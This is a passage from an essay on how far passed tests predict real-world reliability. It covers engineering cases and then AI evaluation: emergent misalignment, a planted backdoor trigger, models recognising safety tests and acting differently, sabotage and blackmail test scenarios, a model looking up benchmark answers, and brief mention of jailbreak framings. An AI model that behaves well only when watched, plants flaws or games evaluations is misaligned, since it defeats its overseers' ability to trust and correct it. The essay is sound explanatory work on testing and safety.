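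Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate far more testing, but as the number of tests grows, other doubts start to dominate, such as whether the software that marks the answers right or wrong is itself reliable. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of one British nuclear power station, Sizewell B, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, while the figure for a newer design was one in a billion. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

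In the same article they recommended separating two questions that engineers often treat as one: how often a program fails and how likely it is to be free of faults. Good design and mathematical proof mainly help answer the second. Reliability engineers, including Littlewood and Strigini, have developed conservative Bayesian methods that use this distinction. The engineer states only as much of a prior as she can defend, such as a 50% probability that the program will never fail, and then calculates the most pessimistic result that any prior with that feature could give.

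If she starts with that 50% and sees *n* clean tests, the worst prior puts the other 50% on a single failure rate, low enough for the program to have survived the tests but high enough that it could well fail on the next run. The chance that the next run fails is then about 0.28/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests it is at most about one in 3,600, whatever else she believes, while Laplace's rule gives one in 1,002. If she can defend a 90% probability of perfection, the limit falls to about one in 25,000. Because clean tests can't count against perfection, the chance that the program never fails, however long people use it, stays at or above the 50% or 90% she started with.

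These methods make explicit that the confidence depends on the initial 50%. Without it, the worst prior would put all its probability on a high failure rate, and no number of passed tests would change that. The engineer still has to justify the 50%. She may be able to do so for a short program backed by a proof, but for a large, complicated one that nobody fully understands, the figure would be little better than a guess.

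### How far must a driverless car drive?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

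That is the easiest version of the task, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at the usual standard of significance. That would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a vehicle's safety by test-driving before they release it.

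Since then, Waymo's fleet has driven nearly as far as the easiest version requires. The company reports over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. At the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. But Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether the fleet drove that far without a death, as Kalra and Paddock described.

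Waymo's record much more strongly supports a different conclusion, that its cars have fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 where the human benchmark would give 58. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. Kalra and Paddock's calculations lead us to expect this, since a comparison needs far fewer miles when the events are more common and the difference is large. For injuries of any severity, they estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to reveal an improvement of only 20%.

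Their conclusion about testing before release still holds, because the company gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers. The record is also a limited sample. Analysts cautioned that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). And when a developer keeps improving its software, each version is in effect a different driver, and the latest has driven only some of the miles.

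### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three treats every pass alike, but some passes are closer to failure than others. A bridge passes whether it carries a lorry without moving or creaks under the load. If engineers can measure how close the bridge came to failing in each test, they may be able to forecast failures they have never seen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for AI systems that answer questions in text. These systems choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They could estimate it by sending the query many times, or calculate it for one particular answer from the probabilities the system assigns to words.

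The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set and keeping the ten highest. It then transforms these so that, if the theory behind the method holds, they lie on a straight line when plotted against how rare such queries are. The last step is to fit the line and extend it to rarer queries. Hydrologists use similar mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

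Here is an invented example of a pattern that fits such a line:

| How rare the query is | Chance that it elicits a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 |

Each time the queries become ten times rarer, the number of zeros in the odds of a harmful answer halves. A developer who tried 100 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But if she measured each query's probability of producing one and extended the trend, she could predict that one query among 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about a third of the time.

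To test the method, Jones and colleagues had one AI system write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true figure for four Anthropic models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further out. Guessing too low is the worse mistake in a safety test, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores.

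Jones and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a system would seek power or resist shutdown, varying the system's setup instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a system's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

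A forecast like this gets more out of a thousand tests than the rule of three does, but only by assuming that the ten worst queries lie on the same line as queries a thousand times rarer. The rule of three assumes nothing about how the risk varies between queries. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, although they note that people send such systems billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not examine how well the forecast works when the queries in use differ from those tested.

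The line can fail even when the source stays the same. Suppose a certain odd phrase always gets a harmful answer, but only one query in a million contains it. A thousand test queries would probably not include the phrase, so the ten worst of them would not reveal it.

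## From tested to untested inputs in programs and AI systems

Programmers were dealing with rare inputs like that odd phrase long before language models existed. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and still contain a bug, or mistake, that makes it fail on the next one, even if nothing about that input looks unusual. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known warning about this in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

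His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, or about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

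"Never" is a slight exaggeration, because a tester can prove a program correct by trying every input if there are few enough of them, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Computers are also faster now, and at a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's test would take about seven months. But today's processors multiply 64-digit binary numbers, and checking every pair would take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion pairs a second.

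### Why a program can fail at one input and work at its neighbours

A metal bar that holds 100 kilograms and 120 kilograms will almost certainly hold 110, because the strain on it changes gradually with the load. Programs often lack this smoothness because they follow different instructions or look up different table entries depending on the input. A tiny change in the input can therefore lead to a part of the program that no test has reached.

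In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was giving wrong answers to some division problems. It calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, but dividing by 3,145,728 gave the right answer. The processor used a table of about a thousand entries for division, and five of them were missing. Intel estimated that the flaw affected one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

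Those billion correct answers would have been excellent evidence that the next random division would come out right, but they would not have shown that the processor was free of faults. Dijkstra made this second point in *On the reliability of programs*, where he called testing by samples "hopelessly inadequate" for establishing that a multiplier is correct, because whole classes of critical cases can go untested. Locke likewise argued that tested instances can't give certainty about untested ones.

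Dijkstra observed that a program with many components has little chance of being correct unless each component is extremely reliable. Similarly, if each of a thousand lumps of gold is 99% likely to flatten, at least one will almost certainly be brittle.

### Two inductions in a trained system

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a neural network acquires its rules from training examples, so its answers to new inputs already involve an induction. Pietsch describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as reasoning inductively from known to unknown sequences of words. The tester makes a separate induction, from how the system did in her tests to how it will do in use.

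Either induction can succeed when the other fails. Suppose a system learns to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays. The staff there use a portable scanner for the sickest patients, so the system learns to associate that scanner's images with pneumonia. This rule fails at hospitals that use portable scanners for everyone. If the tester tries X-rays from several hospitals and sees the accuracy fall, she will correctly predict that the system will do badly elsewhere, so her induction succeeds although the system's has failed. But if she tests it only on new X-rays from the original hospital, it will get an excellent score, and she may wrongly expect it to do as well everywhere.

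Her mistake was to overlook a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a system was tested and those it receives in use. Some shifts only change how common each sort of input is. Suppose the system is right about 99% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. It will score about 97% on a group that is 90% young, and about 82% at a clinic where 90% of the patients are old. A tester who recorded her results by age could predict this drop before the clinic opened. She could not do the same for a new type of scanner, because she would have no results for it.

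### What a test result needs to support a prediction

Kaur gives three conditions that a safety test must meet before its result can support a prediction about use. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. Its inputs must represent those the system will meet. And a pass must be evidence of something beyond the test items themselves, because the system may have learned only to pass those items.

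Detecting rarer harms requires larger tests. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a system gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, seven of the eight suites are large enough that it would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. None is large enough for a rate of 0.1%. A system with that rate would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time.

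Comparing two systems takes more prompts. The eight suites would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per system. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, and one of the suites tests whether systems refuse harmless requests. So the figures show what a suite of each size could detect, not how good each suite is.

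The calculations also treat each prompt as an independent trial. But people who write test suites often produce many variations on one template, and a system that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect agreement). For groups of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. A system with a 1% harm rate would then have roughly a one in five chance of a clean result, instead of one in 200.

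Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate what share of prompts may lead to a harmful response, but not what share of the responses users receive would be harmful.

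To see whether test prompts resemble real ones, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set called HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts from the test sets scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real questions. The gap isn't surprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble requests from people who do, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests.

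Enlarging a sample does not help if the added cases are unrepresentative in the same way, as with the tin that a workshop hammered only in July. If a system refuses harmful requests in English but grants them in Welsh, testing it with a million English prompts will not reveal this failure.

A system may also pass a test because it recognises the usual wording of dangerous requests. People have got round refusals by putting requests in code, writing them in the past tense, translating them or presenting them as part of a story. Kaur therefore wants developers to report how consistently a system treats different versions of the same request, and how well it resists kinds of attack that the original test didn't include.

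### Identical behaviour, opposite choices

Even a perfect record of how a system behaves in one setting may not determine what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. They assume that the AI has an internal model of what causes what, that this model correctly predicts how both treatments affect ordinary patients, and that the AI always chooses the treatment the model predicts will work better. An observer has seen the results of both treatments but cannot see the internal model.

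Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take another drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Which treatment will it choose? There are five equally common kinds of patient, whom nobody can tell apart in advance. The table gives the results for ordinary patients, followed by what two possible internal models predict for patients on the extra drug:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the extra drug | Treatments that work without it | With it, according to the model favouring B | With it, according to the model favouring A |
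|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Raised | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Raised | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Raised | Neither | B | A |

Without the extra drug, treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and both models predict this exactly. With the drug, one model predicts that A will work for 20% and B for 80%, so an AI with that model chooses B. The other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B, so an AI with that model chooses A. The observer cannot tell from what she has seen which model the AI has.

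The models differ only on patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has treated while their blood pressure was normal. They match on kinds 1 and 4 because those patients had normal blood pressure anyway, so the extra drug changes nothing for them. Kinds 1 and 4 give B a lead of 20 percentage points over A. The other three kinds make up 60% of patients, so they could raise or lower that lead by up to 60 points. The observer can therefore conclude only that the AI's model puts B between 40 points behind A and 80 points ahead.

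Their main theorem generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out a choice in the new setting if and only if some alternative would still do better even on the worst assumptions about everything she has not seen. In the example, suppose 80% of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, and B worked for all of these and A for half. This group alone would put B ahead by 40 points. Even if A worked for all the remaining patients and B for none of them, the lead would shrink by only 20 points, so the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose A. She can thus use past behaviour to rule out choices in a new setting when the old setting contained enough cases like the new ones.

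Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows only that something has changed the patients' blood pressure, but not how, she cannot rule out any choice. Watching the AI in several settings can narrow the possibilities. Real systems may be harder to predict than the imaginary one, because their internal models may be wrong even about familiar cases and they may pursue a goal slightly different from recovery.

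The theorem covers only which models an observer can exclude with certainty, not how likely the remaining ones are. A doctor might think it makes little difference whether a patient's blood pressure is normal naturally or because of a drug. She could then use the results for kinds 1 and 4 to predict those for everyone, and if the AI's model also reflected this, she would expect it to choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that such assumptions narrow the range. But the observer has to get them from medicine, because the AI's past choices fit both models.

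### Good records that did not carry over

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that training a model on one task can unexpectedly change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on 6,000 examples of answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or dangerous, including some that said AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. Another copy, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that said it was for a security class, gave almost none.

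The general rate was lower than 20%, at about 6% on a wider set of questions. But a tester who had examined only the retrained model's code would have had no reason to expect even 6%.

In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave hostile or dangerous answers to the eight questions about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker could have asked hundreds of questions and seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that such a model can exist and pass ordinary tests, but because the researchers planted the marker deliberately, it doesn't show how often one arises by accident.

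Waymo's driverless cars are an example from ordinary use. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

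These facts are consistent. Suppose the cars meet such a closure once every million miles and mishandle it every time. Over 270 million miles they would make 270 mistakes, and if none of these hurt anyone, they would not affect the injury rate. The injury record is strong evidence that the cars are safe on an average mile of the sort they have driven, but weak evidence about how they handle construction closures, which are rare, and about whether they obey road closures, which it doesn't measure.

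### What Arvan's argument establishes

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks AI systems will go on surprising their developers however much they test. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that nobody can ever show that a language model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts in line with human values. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. To know that a model is aligned, people would have to know how it would behave in every situation it might meet, and there is no end to these.
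2. They can test only a tiny fraction of those situations. Nobody has tested how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, for example.
3. Any results that fit an aligned rule also fit infinitely many misaligned rules, which differ from it only in situations nobody has tested.
4. So no test results can show that the model follows the aligned rule.

He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lie after that. No model gained that power on the date, but anyone can write the same rule with a later one.

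This is Goodman's grue problem again, and it succeeds as an argument against certainty. But Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence, because there are infinitely more misaligned rules. This doesn't follow. Suppose a tester is 99% confident that a model will stay honest. She can assign a probability of 0.5% to the model turning dishonest after one year, 0.25% after two years, 0.125% after three, and so on forever. These infinitely many possibilities have a total probability of only 1%.

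Arvan could fairly ask what entitles her to start with 99%, since her tests cannot justify that figure. A LessWrong post, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, develops this objection by comparing language models with gravity. All our experience of gravity fits the theory that it will stop working in 2030, but people can reasonably dismiss that theory because simple explanations tend to be right about nature. The post argues that strange rules in a language model are harder to dismiss, because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

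Built systems sometimes follow rules that change with the date. On 31 December 2008, thousands of Microsoft's Zune music players froze. They had worked for more than two years, but their software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. A sceptic about gravity can't point to a similar example. However, programmers often make mistakes with leap years, and a tester who knew this could have found the Zune's bug by setting the clock forward, though she would have had much less reason to try every other date.

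One commenter objects that the post's argument would also imply that nobody could make a processor that divides reliably, since nobody can test every division it might perform. Yet after a recall that cost it $475 million, Intel turned to mathematical methods of checking its designs, and the commenter says it has not had to make another major recall for a design mistake of that kind. The commenter admits that a comparable method for a superhuman AI would be far harder to develop. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a system that can't be tested on every input must be unreliable, but it gives no reason to trust any particular language model.

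Arvan has another argument that doesn't depend on counting rules. He says that models learn to reason strategically and that a misaligned model's best strategy would be to hide its goals. If so, rules under which a model behaves well only until it gains power deserve more weight than rules about arbitrary dates. But people can find out whether models reason this way only by observing some models and drawing conclusions about others. Arvan does this himself when he cites chatbots' threats to users as evidence that developers have not solved the problem.

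His remedy also relies on induction. He thinks people can adequately align AI only as they align one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. A rule such as "respond to deterrence until 2040" fits all the evidence for this policy too. If past behaviour gave no support to predictions about a model, nobody would have reason to expect deterrence to work on it. So Arvan establishes that tests cannot make anyone certain that a model is aligned, and that a tester needs some further reason to think strange rules improbable, but not that tests give her no support.

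### How testers can improve their judgement

A tester who can run only a fixed number of tests can usually learn more by varying them than by repeating them. Suppose she can run 1,000 prompts and expects requests in ten languages. If she runs them all in English and sees no failures, she can put the failure rate in English below about 0.3%, but she has no results for the other nine languages. If she instead runs 100 prompts in each language and sees no failures, she can only put each rate below about 3%, but she would almost certainly have seen failures in any language where the system failed a tenth of the time.

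Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations. But many faults depend on only one or two settings, so testers can use pairwise testing, which covers every possible state of every pair of settings with as few as six combinations. This may miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once, so it works best when the tester has some reason to think such faults are rare.

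She still has to think of the conditions to vary. Staged release, in which developers give a system to a few users before everyone else, can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. Suppose a fault causes harm once in every 10,000 uses, and people will use the system ten million times in its first week. If everyone gets the system at once, the fault will cause harm about 1,000 times that week. If 1% of users get it first, the fault will cause harm about ten times, which may be enough for the developers to notice it and stop the release.

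This approach only works if early users are like later ones. Enthusiasts who volunteer to try a new system may use it quite differently from those who come later. The approach is also unsuitable when a single failure would be catastrophic, and some situations can't be tested on a small scale. Giving a system control of one town's power supply, for example, would not show how it would behave with control of a country's.

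After release, developers can monitor both the system's failures and its inputs. Monitoring inputs can reveal a distribution shift before anyone knows whether the system's answers are right. A hospital that sees the average age of its patients rise can immediately check the system's record on older patients. Counting failures takes longer and may miss many of them. If users report only half the failures they see, ten reports mean about twenty failures. When monitoring does find a problem, developers may be able to withdraw the system only from the conditions where their evidence proved unreliable, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway rides but kept its cars on city streets.

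Developers can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required them. A good safety case states what each piece of evidence assumes, so that others can challenge the assumptions and watch for signs that they have failed. Part of one for a medical AI might look like this:

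| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| It usually recommends the better treatment | A trial with 2,000 patients | Future patients will be like those in the trial | The average age of patients rises |
| It will not advise patients on the extra drug | The clinic's rules exclude them | Doctors know what their patients are taking | Pharmacy records show the drug among its patients |
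| Doctors will catch most bad advice | They caught 48 of 50 errors that testers planted | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones | Doctors start accepting advice without reading it |

Writing down the assumptions also shows where further work would help most. Suppose the developers are 95% sure that future patients will be like those in the trial, and the trial makes it 99.9% likely that the system is safe for such patients. If the developers know nothing about how safe it is for other patients, they can claim only about 95% confidence overall. A trial with a hundred times as many patients of the same sort would barely raise that figure, but finding out who the future patients will be could raise it much more.

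Combining several pieces of evidence is harder. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece could change a reasonable person's belief, and rejecting any safety case that claims more confidence than all its evidence together could support. But Kaur has not worked out how to add up these limits, and doubts whether the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with arguments that nobody can quantify. The pieces of evidence may also depend on one another. If the trial and the test with planted errors took place at the same unusually well-run hospital, both could be misleading for the same reason.

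## When a system can tell that it is being tested

A lump of gold flattens in the same way whether an assayer strikes it as a test or an apprentice drops a hammer on it. The blow may harden the metal, but being examined has no effect on it. People, however, change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so a policeman who judged traffic speeds from inside a marked car would underestimate them.

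Machines can behave in the same way. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. On the road, according to American regulators, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Running the official test on a thousand more of them would only have produced more good results.

Inferring how a thing will behave in use from how it behaved in tests assumes that being tested does not change its behaviour. This assumption can fail even when the test inputs are otherwise representative of real ones, and it is hard to check because any check is itself a test. Nobody takes the grue rule about emeralds seriously, but a similar rule, "clean if tested, dirty otherwise", was true of these cars.

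A system can come to behave differently under testing without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they checked the organisms' replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times, though they had no awareness of being tested. So a system can "recognise" a test simply because something in it distinguishes tests from other inputs.

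### What a thousand clean tests are worth

Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then, if it passes them all, releases it for 10,000 uses. The company initially puts the probability that the system is misaligned at 50%. An aligned system always tries to write secure code and, they assume for simplicity, never fails. A misaligned one deliberately writes code with a security flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not the task is a test.

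By Bayes' rule, after a clean test record, the odds that a system is misaligned equal the odds before the tests, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned system would produce a clean record and divided by the chance that an aligned system would.

1. An aligned system is certain to produce a clean record, so its chance is 1.
2. A misaligned system gets through one test with a chance of 0.99, and through all 1,000 with a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043.
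3. Even odds multiplied by 0.000043 are about 1 to 23,000.

A clean record is not evidence of alignment if a misaligned system would recognise every test and write secure code in all of them, while still planting flaws in 1% of real tasks. Its chance of a clean record would be 1, the same as the aligned system's, so the odds would stay even. A million clean tests would not change them. If the system is misaligned, it will plant about 100 flaws in its 10,000 uses. If it also planted a flaw in one of every 100,000 tests, the original clean record would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 49.8%.

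A tester will rarely know which of these situations she is in. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a misaligned system would recognise every test and behave well in it, and a 90% chance that it would misbehave at the same rate everywhere. A misaligned system then has just over a 10% chance of a clean record, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 9%. This is substantial support for alignment, but more tests of the same kind cannot lower the probability below about 9%. To lower it further, she has to learn more about whether a misaligned system would recognise the tests.

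So passed tests sometimes give almost no support, not merely less than certainty. This differs from Hume's case because the conclusion depends on a particular claim about the system, which may be false and which people can investigate. Failed tests still provide evidence. In the example, a single deliberate flaw proves that the system is misaligned, even if it recognised the test.

### When it recognises only some of the tests

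Now suppose that a misaligned system behaves well in the tests it recognises and plants flaws in 1% of the others. Only the unrecognised tests count:

| Share of 1,000 tests it recognises | Tests that count | Chance that a misaligned system passes them all | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 37% | 27% |
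| 99% | 10 | 90% | 47% |
| All | 0 | 100% | 50% |

On these assumptions, the tester can make up for the tests that the system recognises by running more. If the system recognises 90% of them, 10,000 tests include 1,000 that it does not recognise, which is enough to restore the original odds of 1 to 23,000.

However, this assumes that when the system cannot tell whether an input is a test, it treats the input as real use. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a system that misbehaves only when it sees something that could not occur in a test. Such a system passes every test, however many we run. If one real task in a hundred contains such a sign, the system will cause harm about 100 times in 10,000 uses. So whether extra tests help depends on how the system behaves when it is unsure, and we cannot learn this from the test results.

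Even perfectly realistic tests would leave some doubt. Suppose a misaligned system cannot distinguish tests from use but can choose how often to misbehave. If it misbehaves often, it will fail a test, and the company will not release it. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that it would plant the most flaws, on average, by misbehaving at a rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it would plant about ten flaws instead of 100. A system that passed every test would still have a 27% probability of being misaligned, but the tests would have had a good chance of catching a misaligned system and would have limited the damage if they didn't. This result holds only if the testers notice every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues offer all these models as illustrations, not descriptions of real systems.

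### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have three ways to find out whether a language model recognises an evaluation. They can ask it, look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, or examine its internal activity. These methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, the share of evaluations they identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. But the share in which they mentioned being evaluated without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was easier to test.

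Counts of such remarks also depend on what qualifies. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), used another AI system as a judge and told it that acknowledging a task was not enough; the model had to show that it took the request for an assessment rather than a genuine need. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), used a similarly cautious judge. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test from each of six models that anyone can download. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it recognised the test, although in all six the internal activity differed between test prompts and real conversations.

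Models mention the possibility of a test more often in elaborate simulations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned in writing before acting, and in 12.7% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%.

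Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. It did so for 99.7% of the questions in a well-known multiple-choice exam, but for only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also did so for 14.8% of messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. This model seems to notice exam questions much more readily than safety tests, and it sometimes mistakes ordinary use for a test. (Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot themselves.)

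The most recent figures from a developer are in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the new model. Anthropic says that 43% of transcripts from its automated audits scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 requires internal evidence that treating the situation as a test shaped something the model did, so the 43% should not include cases where the model noticed a test but did not act differently because of it. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card includes little or nothing about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

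Models from more than one company can detect when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

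Some testers have already discarded results for this reason. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which put the model in extreme situations where it might commit blackmail or attempt murder. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said the model had mentioned being in a test so often that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked too often on being tested.

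### Whether recognition changes what they do

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the newer model noticed such tests without being told, a tester might record a rate near 7% when the rate in use was closer to 34%.

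*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how far models' own values bias their answers, has a similar result. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that a formatting cue common in alignment tests only slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable group of models. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers added remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and the answers changed little if at all. They also cite one in which similar changes altered how often models acted covertly, and another in which the direction of the effect varied between models.

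Anthropic has tried to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the company's roughly 2,300 automated investigations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of them. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and misaligned behaviour remained rarer than in two earlier models tested without suppression. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but it probably was safer than the two earlier models.

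A model that recognises a test of ability can also distort the result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and obtained the answers directly, so its score overstated how well it could do the research.

The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that it can change between versions. These findings therefore do not support a single correction that testers could apply to every result. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model detecting the test itself, because the announcement may work partly as an instruction to behave well.

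### What testers can do

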